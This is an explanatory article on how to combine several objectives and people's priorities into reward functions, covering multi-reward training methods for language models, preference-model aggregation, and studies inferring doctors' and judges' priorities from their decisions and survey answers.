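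In the first test, models were trained to call software tools correctly and in the right format. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers), average accuracy over five runs was 32.8 percent with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO. The share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7 percent with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also separate the two groups in the example, but a model trained that way never learned the format.

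The second test rewarded maths answers that were correct and at most 4,000 tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that language models write in. The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult maths competition.

| Model | Correct: untrained | Correct: GRPO | Correct: GDPO | Too long: GRPO | Too long: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
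| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Between 71 and 92 percent of the untrained models' answers were too long. Both methods made the answers much shorter but somewhat less accurate. Across all five maths tests and three models, GDPO kept more answers within the limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, but it was more accurate in only ten. GRPO was more accurate in four, by less than one percentage point each time, and one was a tie. Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO therefore holds for length but not for accuracy.

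Normalising each reward separately also changes what the weights mean. Suppose a group has 16 answers, of which eight are correct and 15 are short enough, and the one long answer is correct. With equal weights, GRPO gives the long correct answer and a short wrong answer the same advantage, since each has a total reward of 1. GDPO gives the long correct answer an advantage of about −2.8 and each short wrong answer one of about −0.7. It discourages the long correct answer more only because long answers happen to be rare in that group.

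This may not matter when the original scales are arbitrary. In the tool test, for example, correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, warns that widely varying rewards can dominate a plain sum. But sometimes the scale reflects a deliberate judgement, such as how many broad prescriptions are worth one cured infection. Unlike a plain sum, GDPO does not preserve that exchange rate within each group.

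Weights can fail to express priorities under either method. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the 7B model's emphasis on length by lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. The share of overlong AIME answers moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, because staying short is so much easier than being correct that the model learned it anyway. They had more success when they gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME then rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. This condition sets an order of priority directly, which is closer to how a doctor might choose a drug, requiring first that it work and then preferring a lower price.

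Other researchers quickly adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model to search for information, and *C-MORAL* (2026) uses it to optimise molecules for several properties. In Liu and colleagues' tests, programs computed all the rewards, so the results show how well a model meets stated aims, but not whether those aims match anyone's priorities.

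### One preference model for people with different criteria

Safe RLHF separated its data by criterion. Developers who don't do this train one preference model on comparisons that people made by different criteria, and the model still has to produce a single ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is or which criterion the rater applied. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs ranks the answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the alternatives.

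Suppose raters judge 60 percent of comparisons on helpfulness and 40 percent on harmlessness. Answer A is very helpful but risky. Answer B is safe and fairly helpful. Answer C is a muddled version of B, a little worse on both criteria but still safer than A. The helpfulness raters rank them A, B, C, and the harmlessness raters rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
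|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The preference model ranks B first, although A beats B in 60 percent of their direct comparisons. Without C in the data, A would come first. The balance between helpfulness and harm, which nobody chose, therefore depends on which other answers happened to be in the training set.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the helpfulness raters falsely ranked C above B, B's average would fall to 40 percent and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

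Counting wins also ignores how much each person gains or loses. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users have high incomes. Suppose that reading about a grant for low-income students gives 80 percent of users 1 unit less benefit, so they slightly prefer answers without it, and gives the other 20 percent 10 units more. Including the grant raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, but answers that include it lose 80 percent of the comparisons, so the model learns to leave it out.

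Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range is a sign that people disagree or that two criteria conflict. In a public dataset where human raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without labels showing which criterion applied to each pair. Marking down answers with a wide range also made the model less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot to break its rules.

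### Letting raters say that they can't choose

Another approach is to change the question that raters answer. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a rater answer that the first option is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable because each is better in some way. Researchers usually discard comparisons of the last type as noise, but Drago and colleagues treat them as information about where the objectives conflict.

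The model gives each option a vector of utilities and uses the differences between the two vectors to predict the rater's answer. With two objectives and one reasonable choice of settings, differences of (3, 3) give an 84 percent chance that the rater prefers the first option, while differences of (3, −3) give a 94 percent chance that the rater answers "incomparable".

The extra answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that handles all four answers sensibly can have a convex loss (one with a single valley), so training may settle on a solution that isn't the best. They also assume the designer already knows how many objectives the rater has in mind. When the rater is a judge or a doctor, that number may be one of the things the designer is trying to find out.

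### Floors and run-time weights

Rewards-in-Context (RiC) and PARM apply the idea of one network for every set of weights to language models, so that users can set the balance between rewards after training. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) object in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* that users seldom think in numerical weights and may not know what they would get by asking for "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe".

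MOPO maximises one main objective and sets a minimum for each of the others. It works directly with preferences, so a minimum of 0.5 on harmlessness would mean that the new model's answers must have at least a 50% chance of being preferred to existing answers on harmlessness. Because MOPO estimates these probabilities from limited data, it applies the minimum to a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

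Agnihotri and colleagues say that the right floors are unknown in practice, so the algorithm regularly resets each one to a fraction of what the model currently achieves. If that fraction is 0.9 and the model wins 60 percent of comparisons on harmlessness, the new floor is 54 percent. This prevents large losses on an objective, but the floor is based on the model's recent performance rather than a person's view of what is acceptable.

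In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful, harmless and funny, and tested it on 2,000 prompts. Higher values in the table are better.

| Method | Helpful | Humour | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| RiC | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Training on helpfulness alone made the model less harmless and less funny, as expected when those aims have zero weight. MOPO beats RiC on all three objectives, but PARM is more harmless than MOPO, so the choice between those two depends on how much harmlessness matters. On a smaller model trained only for helpfulness and harmlessness, MOPO led PARM by 0.01 and 0.02 on the two objectives, well within the variation between runs.

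The prompts came from a dataset with human preference annotations, but the numbers in the table come from three models that scored each method's answers. People might rank the answers differently.

### A reward model for every teacher

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates people as well as criteria. It learns a reward model for each "teacher" and then trains a set of policies that strike different balances between the teachers. Each teacher can pick the policy that suits them best, and nobody has to state weights in advance.

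Training starts with a period of free exploration, in which a simulated robot tries out varied movements. The system then repeats two stages:

1. Show each teacher pairs of short clips and ask which is better, and use the answers to update that teacher's reward model.
2. Train the policies on different weighted sums of the teachers' predicted rewards.

All the policies learn from a shared store of past experience. Whenever a reward model changes, the system recalculates the rewards for everything in the store, so no policy trains on outdated ones.

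The main experiments used four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and closing a drawer with a robot arm. In a running task, teacher A preferred speed and teacher B preferred slow, energy-saving movement. Each teacher was a program that compared clips using a formula hidden from the policies. LEMUR performed closest to an ideal system trained on the true formulas. Pooling all the feedback into one reward model led to almost no progress, as did learning separate reward models but training a single policy on their average.

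The design of the last two comparisons favours LEMUR. The researchers scored each system by the best policy it offered each teacher, and LEMUR had six policies while the pooled and averaged systems had one, which couldn't be both the fastest and the most efficient way to run. PbMORL, an earlier method, is a fairer comparison because it also had six policies, but it trained one reward model on everyone's feedback. Adikari and colleagues compared the two by hypervolume, the amount of the space of outcomes that a set of policies covers. On a hopping task, LEMUR scored 3.67 million and PbMORL 2.27 million. On the other three tasks, the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Keeping the teachers separate therefore clearly helped on one of the four tasks, although LEMUR's policies were also more evenly spread along the front.

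Programs are also easier to learn from than people. LEMUR's standard version uses the weights each teacher gives to the underlying components, such as speed and energy use, and collects judgements under slightly varied weights. A program can make these judgements exactly, but a person would struggle to. Adikari and colleagues report that a version without access to those weights still found good compromises, and that performance remained reasonable when they reversed up to 15 percent of the answers at random. The standard setting used 3,900 comparisons per teacher in the running task, though 260 were enough for adequate policies.

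The researchers also ran a small trial with themselves as the human teachers. One was told to prefer fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each compared 200 pairs of video clips in less than half an hour. A policy trained only on the first person's answers took long, bounding strides, and one trained only on the second's moved in a low crouch. LEMUR produced a policy between the two. The trial shows that the method can learn from human answers, but both teachers knew how the system worked, and each had been assigned a single clear aim. A doctor or judge would bring several aims of their own and might not be able to say how they combine them.

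## Inferring experts' priorities from their decisions

Researchers can infer experts' priorities from their past decisions. Economists call a priority inferred this way a revealed preference. For example, a doctor who withholds antibiotics from a patient with a probable bacterial infection seems to care a lot about limiting antibiotic resistance. But she may instead have misjudged the patient's risk, or learned something during the examination that she did not write down.

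In *Provider Effects in Antibiotic Prescribing*, Huang and Ullrich (2024) studied Danish patients whose doctors left their practices. They estimated that practice style explains 49 percent of the differences in antibiotic use between primary care providers, and found no evidence that heavy prescribing led to better treatment. But practice style includes a doctor's skill, information and values, and a prescribing rate does not show how much each contributes.

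### Three explanations for the same prescriptions

Suppose doctors A and B each see 100 patients with a suspected urinary infection. Of each doctor's patients, 30 have an 80 percent risk of a bacterial infection, 30 have a 50 percent risk and 40 have a 10 percent risk. Doctor A prescribes antibiotics to the 60 patients in the two higher-risk groups, while doctor B prescribes only to the 30 at highest risk.

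If leaving a bacterial infection untreated does 1 unit of harm, and the resistance that one prescription promotes does β units, a doctor should prescribe whenever the probability of infection is greater than β. The table lists three explanations for the difference between A and B.

| Explanation | A's β | B's β | A's estimate for the 50 percent group | B's estimate for the 50 percent group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
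| They have different values | 0.4 | 0.6 | 50% | 50% |
| B underestimates the risk | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% | 30% |
| A overestimates the risk | 0.6 | 0.6 | 70% | 50% |

Every row predicts the same prescription for any given patient. Laboratory results would not show which explanation is right, because about 15 of the 30 patients in the middle group will turn out to be infected in any case. But the explanation matters in practice. If B had underestimated the risks, telling B the true risks would lead B to treat 30 more patients, but it would change nothing if B simply cared more about resistance.

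Laboratory results are better for detecting differences in information. If A's clinic had a microscope and A used it to find and treat mainly the infected patients in the middle group, A's prescriptions would match the later results better than chance.

### Skill and values in Danish clinics

Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, tried to separate doctors' skill from their values using 42,480 consultations at 194 Danish clinics. The doctors had to decide before a laboratory result showed whether the patient had a bacterial infection, and this result was available whatever they decided. A machine learning model estimated each patient's risk from 1,215 variables, including age, past prescriptions and the medical history of other people in the household.

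The method compares clinics by the shares of infected and uninfected patients who got an antibiotic at the first visit. The revised version of Ribers and Ullrich's *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill* (2023) analysed 36,972 consultations, in which these shares averaged 60 and 26 percent. A clinic with similar patients that treated 45 percent of the infected and 15 percent of the uninfected could be as skilled as the average clinic but give more weight to resistance. One that treated 70 and 20 percent must have had better information than the average clinic, whatever its values.

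Ribers and Ullrich estimate three parameters for each clinic. The first measures the noise in the doctors' reading of the patient's background and medical history, and the second measures the noise in what they learn from the examination and quick tests. Less noise means more skill. The third, β, is the weight on resistance relative to the patient's sickness.

Doctors' treatment decisions can show how much they rely on patients' histories and how much on the examination. Among patients with the same predicted risk, a doctor who relied only on histories would treat the infected and uninfected equally often, while one who relied only on the examination would treat more of the infected. The second doctor would also ignore differences in predicted risk between patients. The estimates suggest that most doctors rely more on the examination, and over a third seem not to use the histories at all.

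The model can recover β only because it assumes that doctors may be imprecise but are not systematically wrong. Under this assumption, each doctor knows how reliable her own information is and combines it correctly. If doctor B in the example had underestimated the risk, the model would tend to attribute B's caution to a high β.

The laboratory data also cover only some of the doctors' work. In the revised study, about 35 percent of patients with a urinary consultation had a laboratory test at a first visit. Doctors usually order laboratory tests when the quick tests are inconclusive, so the estimated weights may not apply to clearer cases.

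### What the weight means for one patient

In the 2020 study, β averaged 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between clinics. The average doctor therefore treats the resistance caused by one prescription as slightly more than half as bad as leaving one infected patient untreated until the laboratory result arrives.

For a patient with a 50 percent chance of infection, waiting has an expected loss of 0.50 and prescribing has a loss of 0.56, so the average doctor waits. A doctor whose β is one standard deviation below the mean, at 0.43, prescribes.

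The revised study puts the mean at 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so by this estimate the average doctor would prescribe to this patient. Both versions use much the same data, so the change probably comes mainly from the model. The revised model assumes that doctors know how common infection is among the patients their clinic tests, whereas the earlier model assumed that they interpreted their information without knowing this. A hospital that wanted to build Danish doctors' priorities into a prescribing system would have to choose between the two estimates, and the choice would change the recommendation for any patient with a risk between 43 and 56 percent.

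The number also combines a belief with a value. A doctor may have a high β because she thinks each prescription adds a lot to resistance, or because she cares a lot about even a small increase.

The meaning of β also depends on which consequences the model counts. Many untreated patients get an antibiotic a few days later, once the laboratory confirms the infection, and that prescription promotes resistance too. Ribers and Ullrich show that counting these later prescriptions would change the meaning of β but not the results of their policy simulations. In their 2019 study, they used an estimate that 24 percent of patients recover without treatment. At that rate, the revised average of 0.43 corresponds to a weight of about 0.64 on each prescription.

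### Better information or different priorities?

With estimates of skill and values, researchers can simulate changing one while holding the other fixed. Ribers and Ullrich compared three policies: giving doctors the model's predictions, raising every doctor's β (as a tax on antibiotics might), and using a fixed rule to reallocate prescriptions from low-risk to high-risk patients. The 2023 version also tested giving doctors predictions and raising β together. The table shows percentage changes from what the doctors did.

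| Version | Simulated policy | All prescriptions | Infections treated at first visit | Prescriptions to uninfected patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Give doctors predictions | −25.4 | −13.2 | −44.4 |
| 2020 | Raise β | −25.4 | −20.0 | −33.4 |
| 2020 | Reallocate by rule | −10.0 | 0 | −25.2 |
| 2023 | Give doctors predictions | +3.5 | +8.3 | −3.9 |
| 2023 | Raise β | −8.1 | −5.7 | −11.8 |
| 2023 | Give predictions and raise β | −8.1 | 0 | −20.6 |
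| 2023 | Reallocate by rule | −8.9 | 0 | −22.7 |

The 2020 figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results table gives slightly different losses of treated infections, 13.1 percent with predictions and 20.4 percent with a higher β.

In the 2020 version, giving doctors predictions reduces prescribing as much as raising β does, but leaves fewer infections untreated at the first visit. Doctors with predictions avoid about 3.2 prescriptions for each infection they leave untreated at that visit, compared with about 2.1 for doctors who only have a higher β. A doctor who becomes more reluctant to prescribe without getting better at diagnosis will withhold antibiotics from many people who need them.

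The revision confirms this but reverses the main result for predictions. In the new version, doctors who receive predictions prescribe slightly more, because they find more infections they consider worth treating. A health authority that wanted less prescribing would therefore also have to change the doctors' incentives.

The reversal also changes who should favour the policy. On the 2020 figures, an authority's own β must be above about 0.52 for giving doctors predictions to be better than reallocating by rule. In the 2023 version, giving doctors predictions and leaving the decision to them is best for an authority whose β is below about 0.43. An official who cares a great deal about resistance would therefore choose the policy based on the 2020 results but reject it based on the 2023 results.

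The result for reallocation is much more stable. Ribers and Ullrich estimated a reduction of 7.4 percent in 2019, 10.0 percent in 2020 and 8.9 percent in 2023, in each case without treating fewer infections. The rule doesn't depend on the estimated weights, so errors in them don't affect it. But doctors must follow it even when they disagree, and it would leave a sizeable share of clinics worse off, judged by their own estimated priorities.

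### How doctors respond to an AI prediction

The simulations assume that doctors make perfect use of any prediction they receive. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) ran an experiment with 372 Danish primary care physicians to test how doctors use predictions. Each doctor read six patient descriptions, estimated each patient's chance of infection and decided whether to prescribe, then did both again after seeing a test result. The experiment randomly presented results, in equal proportions, as coming from either an AI tool or a urine dipstick, a familiar quick test.

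Both tests were described as positive for 80 percent of infected patients and negative for 60 percent of uninfected ones. For a patient with a 50 percent chance of infection, a positive result should raise the estimate to 67 percent and a negative one should lower it to 25 percent, so the negative result is more informative.

Doctors changed their estimates 41 percent less in response to the AI tool than to the dipstick, and about a third effectively ignored the tool. The doctors recognised that a negative dipstick was more informative than a positive one, but treated positive and negative AI results as equally informative. As a result, they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

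Some doctors saw both the AI and dipstick results, and Huang and colleagues told them when the AI tool had already taken the dipstick into account. These doctors still counted the dipstick as new evidence, so they were more likely to prescribe when both results were positive than after a positive AI result alone.

The experiment also shows how easily revealed preference can mislead. Random assignment made the groups' values the same on average, and the difference in prescriptions after negative results came from how the doctors interpreted the evidence. A researcher who saw only those prescriptions might infer instead that doctors in the AI group cared less about resistance. The tool and patients were hypothetical, and doctors might use a real tool better with training and experience.

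### Could any priorities justify a judge's decisions?

The Danish method produces a precise weight but relies on a detailed model of how doctors think. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) makes fewer assumptions and tests only whether any payoff function within a stated class could justify a judge's bail decisions.

In the simplest version, the judge gives one weight to the mistake of releasing someone who misses court and another to the mistake of jailing someone who would have appeared. The ratio between the weights can take any value, can differ from judge to judge, and can depend on a few facts that the researcher names in advance, such as the defendant's age. Every other fact can affect only the judge's prediction of whether the defendant will appear. The judge may also have any amount of private information that helps with this prediction.

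A judge with such a payoff function has a risk cut-off for each age group, releasing defendants below it and jailing those above it. Among defendants of similar age, then, no group the judge releases should miss court more often than a group the judge jails would have if released.

Nobody knows how often the jailed defendants would have missed court, but more lenient judges' decisions can set an upper limit. An invented example shows how:

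1. A strict judge sees 100 young defendants with short criminal records. He releases 60, of whom 12 miss court, and jails 40.
2. A lenient judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. Even if all ten she jailed would have missed court, the total would be only 28.
3. At most 28 of the strict judge's 100 defendants would therefore miss court. Since 12 of those he released did so, at most 16 of the 40 he jailed would have, or 40 percent.
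4. The strict judge also releases some young defendants with long records, and half of them miss court.

The judge's cut-off must be at least 50 percent to justify releasing the defendants with long records, but at most 40 percent to justify jailing the 40 with short records. No cut-off satisfies both conditions, so no payoff function in the class can justify the decisions. Rambachan calls this a systematic prediction mistake.

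### The result for New York judges

Rambachan applied the test to New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and estimates that at least 20 percent of the 25 judges with the most cases, or at least five judges, make systematic prediction mistakes. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports that the main sample contains 265 judges. The busiest 25 each heard at least 5,000 cases and may not be typical of the rest.

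Rambachan and Ludwig tried several assumptions about what could affect the judges' payoffs: no characteristic of the defendant, race alone, race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony. The finding held under all of these assumptions. The judges who failed the test treated defendants at low and high predicted risk too much alike. A judge who passes may still make mistakes, because the bounds on what jailed defendants would have done if released are often wide.

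The bail simulation in the earlier New York study combined the decisions of all judges. Rambachan points out that such a comparison assumes the judges share the same payoffs and private information. His test examines each judge separately and needs neither assumption.

But the test works only if the researcher limits what may enter the payoff function. If every recorded fact could change how bad it is to jail someone, a judge could have a different cut-off for each kind of defendant, and almost any pattern of decisions could be justified. So if a judge fails the test, either the judge predicted badly or the researcher left something out of the payoff function.

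The test could wrongly classify deliberate leniency as a prediction mistake when a judge considers family circumstances that are missing from the records. If parents of small children miss court more often because they can't find childcare, a judge who knows this but releases them anyway may release people at higher risk than some she jails.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by basing the limits on what the law lets judges consider. Failing the test then shows that a judge departed from the legal standard, even if she predicted perfectly, but it does not show what she values.

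Rambachan also simulated having an algorithm replace the judges who failed the test. Replacing only their decisions at the extremes of predicted risk, where the mistakes occurred, never worsened the results and improved them by up to 20 percent on a cautious measure that combines missed court dates with detention. Replacing all of their decisions could make the same measure up to 25 percent worse, depending on the weight given to each aim. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so the results may not apply to its judges today.

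### Overriding an algorithm at the same release rate

When judges see an algorithm's recommendation and reject it, their decisions provide another kind of evidence about their priorities. In their study of bail, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared judges' overrides with the decisions the algorithm would have made at the same release rate. Using the same rate keeps general leniency out of the comparison, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct before trial, even if she ranks defendants by risk as well as the algorithm does.

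About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen the cases at random. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. A court that banned overrides would lose the benefit of these judges' knowledge.

Holding the release rate fixed controls for a judge's overall preference for release, but not for her preferences about whom to release. So overrides that look random when measured by misconduct alone may follow a consistent principle, such as keeping parents at home.

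### Inverse reinforcement learning

Treating a patient in intensive care involves a sequence of decisions, so a doctor's priorities may show only over the whole course of treatment. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such sequences to search for a reward function that would make the experts' behaviour a good policy. A typical algorithm starts with a candidate reward, finds the treatments that would maximise it, compares them with what the doctors did and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference.

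Many rewards can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits perfectly, because it makes every treatment equally good. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which treatment is best. Even if the scale is fixed by giving a successful treatment a reward of 1, a choice usually reveals only a range of possible rewards. For example, if a doctor knowingly chooses a narrow antibiotic with a 0.80 chance of working over a broad one with a 0.95 chance, we can infer only that she puts the harm of the broad one at 0.15 or more.

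The most serious ambiguity arises when the recorded decisions that served one aim always served another as well. Sepsis, for example, is a life-threatening reaction to infection that often causes dangerously low blood pressure. Suppose the treatments that restored blood pressure in past cases were also the ones that saved lives. A reward for normal blood pressure would then explain the doctors' choices as well as a reward for survival, and more records of the same treatments would not distinguish the two. But if a new drug raised blood pressure without saving anyone, a system trained on the blood-pressure reward would prescribe it.

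Researchers can choose among the rewards by adding assumptions, for example that the simplest reward is correct or that doctors make small random errors. The result then depends partly on those assumptions, just as the Danish estimate of β depended on the model of doctors' beliefs.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes that researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to model clinicians' decisions about sepsis and mechanical ventilation. Its own method is closer to a variant that learns from comparisons between whole courses of treatment. A comparison can show that one course was better than another even if neither was ideal, so the method can learn from imperfect care. The paper also treats any reward function as imperfect evidence of the underlying aim.

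Validating a learned reward is difficult because the system learns from data on past patients and can't safely try new treatments. If its policy agrees with the clinicians, it may have copied their mistakes as well as their priorities. Even if its policy seems likely to save more lives, that doesn't show how clinicians weigh survival against suffering or cost. A stronger test would change what clinicians know, as the Danish experiment did, and check whether the inferred priorities still predict their decisions.

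## Asking people how they trade aims against each other

Researchers who study past prescriptions have to guess what each doctor knew. In a survey, they can give every doctor the same facts about the same imaginary patient, so doctors who choose differently aren't doing so because they were given different information. Economists call priorities learned this way stated preferences. No patient receives the treatment chosen in a survey, so doctors may choose differently there than they would in a clinic.

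### From a choice to a weight

The usual method in health research is the discrete choice experiment. Researchers describe each option by a few attributes, such as how soon a drug relieves symptoms, and give each attribute several levels, such as two, three or five days. They then ask people to choose between options with different levels. *Understanding veterinarians’ antibiotic choices and eliciting acceptable non-inferiority margins for randomized trials* used three such experiments with vets, with scenarios about a dog with diarrhoea, care after surgery and a suspected urinary infection. The simpler scenarios came first to let the vets get used to the format.

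To turn choices into weights, researchers assume that each option has a value V, which is a weighted sum of its attributes' levels. Economists call the unknown weights coefficients. The logit model then predicts choices from the difference between two options' values, using the same formula as the reward models for chatbots. If a share p of people choose option A over option B, the formula implies that

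V_A − V_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose 100 doctors answer two questions about pairs of antibiotics. In the first, drug A relieves symptoms two days sooner than drug B but has a 6 percentage point higher risk of causing resistance, and 62 doctors choose A. In the second, A is one day faster with a 16 point higher risk, and 40 choose A. The difference in value is ln(62/38) = 0.49 for the first pair and ln(40/60) = −0.41 for the second. If a is the value of one day and r is the harm of one percentage point of risk, then

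2a − 6r = 0.49 and a − 16r = −0.41

The solution is a ≈ 0.40 and r ≈ 0.05. Real surveys have more attributes and thousands of answers, so no set of coefficients fits every answer. Software instead finds the set that makes the answers most likely.

The exchange rate between two attributes is the ratio of their coefficients. Here it is 0.40/0.05 = 8, so these doctors would accept 8 percentage points more risk of resistance for relief one day sooner. If one drug worked a day faster than another but was 8 points riskier, the doctors would split evenly between the two. The coefficients have no meaning on their own because their size also depends on how consistently the doctors answered. More consistent answers would have made both coefficients larger, but the ratio could have stayed at 8.

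### What American physicians chose

Hong, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Antibiotic Prescribing Preferences in Community Acquired Pneumonia*, ran a discrete choice experiment with American physicians in June and July 2024. All had prescribed antibiotics in the past year for pneumonia caught outside hospital or for complicated urinary infections. Of the 880 who enrolled, 756 finished. They chose between pairs of imaginary antibiotics that differed in the time until symptoms improved, how often the patient had to take the drug, the risks of serious and of minor side effects, and the risk of future resistance in that patient.

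The researchers report a relative importance score for each attribute, and the scores add up to 100 percent. Overall, symptom improvement scored 28 percent and dosing frequency 27 percent. Physicians working in hospitals gave the most importance to symptom improvement (33 percent), while those treating outpatients gave the most to dosing frequency (31 percent), perhaps because outpatients have no nurse to give them the drug on time. Future resistance came last in every setting and for both diseases, at 7 to 13 percent.

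The importance scores depend on which levels the researchers chose for the survey, so they don't show that physicians care little about resistance. To calculate relative importance, researchers multiply each attribute's coefficient by the gap between its best and worst levels in the survey, then divide by the total for all attributes. The table continues the invented example, with a coefficient of 0.3 for each extra daily dose. The second survey differs from the first only in its wider range of resistance risks.

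| Attribute | First survey: levels | First survey: importance | Second survey: levels | Second survey: importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days until relief | 2 to 5 | 46% | 2 to 5 | 29% |
| Doses a day | 1 to 4 | 35% | 1 to 4 | 22% |
| Risk of resistance | 5% to 15% | 19% | 5% to 45% | 49% |

Resistance goes from last place to first, although the doctors' priorities are the same and one day is still worth 8 percentage points. An engineer who wants to put doctors' priorities into a payoff function should therefore use the coefficients, with their units, and not the importance scores.

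Hong and colleagues also asked only about resistance that would affect the patient's own later treatment, so physicians who worried about resistance in the whole population could not report that concern. The low scores therefore don't contradict the weight of 0.56 that Ribers and Ullrich inferred from Danish decisions. That weight compares the resistance promoted by a prescription with the harm of an untreated infection.

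### A utility function built from prescribers' answers

Howard, Green and colleagues at the University of Liverpool combined stated preferences with predictions in one prescribing system, described in *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection* (*npj Digital Medicine*, January 2026). For each patient, the system calculates the utility of 13 antibiotics and recommends the one with the highest utility.

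The predictions come from 15 models trained on the records of 93,906 patients at a Boston hospital. Thirteen estimate the chance that each antibiotic will work against the patient's bacteria. The other two estimate the risk of toxicity and of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can trigger. Most of the models scored between 0.65 and 0.8 at ranking patients, where guessing would score 0.5.

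The weights come from 49 prescribers in the United Kingdom, who took about nine minutes each to rank 13 fictional antibiotics for a urinary infection. The descriptions covered toxicity, cost, the risk of *C. difficile*, whether the drug was specific to urinary infections, whether it came in oral and intravenous forms, and its World Health Organization category. The Access category contains narrower drugs that are less likely to promote resistance, while Watch and Reserve contain broader ones. Howard and colleagues treated each ranking as a series of choices, first the best of 13, then the best of the remaining 12, and so on, and fitted a logit model to them. Being specific to urinary infections had the largest positive weight, toxicity had the largest negative weight, and cost had the least influence.

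The utility of a drug for a patient is

U = p × (O + C + S)

where p is the chance that the drug acts on the bacteria, O covers the predicted harms, C covers fixed characteristics such as the Access category, and S is a safety term for severe illness. A desirable characteristic with weight w adds w if the drug has it. A harm with weight w and probability k adds |w| × (1 − k), so a drug that is certain to be harmless earns the full weight. The safety term is the weight on having an intravenous form, multiplied by eᵃ, where a runs from 0 for the least ill patients to 3 for the most ill. At a = 3 this multiplies the weight by about 20.

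Suppose the weights are −2 for toxicity, 1 for an oral form and 0.2 for an intravenous form. A narrow oral drug has a 0.80 chance of working and a 0.10 risk of toxicity. A broad intravenous drug has a 0.95 chance of working and a 0.20 risk.

| Severity | Narrow oral drug | Broad intravenous drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 × (1.8 + 1) = 2.24 | 0.95 × (1.6 + 0.2) = 1.71 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.95 × (1.6 + 0.54) = 2.04 |
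| 2 | 2.24 | 0.95 × (1.6 + 1.48) = 2.92 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 0.95 × (1.6 + 4.02) = 5.34 |

The recommendation switches to the intravenous drug at severity 2. Severity enters only through the intravenous term, so it never changes the ranking of two drugs that both lack an intravenous form, even if one is much more likely to work.

The formula also sets a trade-off that the prescribers were not asked about. The fictional drugs were equally likely to work, so the rankings can't show how much toxicity or broad prescribing a doctor would accept for a better chance of curing the patient. Howard and colleagues set that exchange rate themselves by multiplying everything by p. In the example, the intravenous drug would lose at severity 0 even if it were certain to work, because its utility would be only 1.8. A prescriber might object to that result even while agreeing with every weight in the brackets.

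### Fewer intravenous drugs, or missing aims?

Howard and colleagues compared the system's choices with what doctors had prescribed to 336 patients in the Boston hospital's emergency department. All the patients had bacteria in their urine, and the laboratory had tested which drugs worked against the bacteria.

| Drug chosen | System | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the bacteria | 83.6% | 79.5% |
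| Acts on the bacteria and is in the Access category | 75.6% | 11.9% |
| Acts on the bacteria and has an oral form | 69.0% | 22.6% |
| Acts on the bacteria and has an intravenous form | 31.2% | 65.8% |

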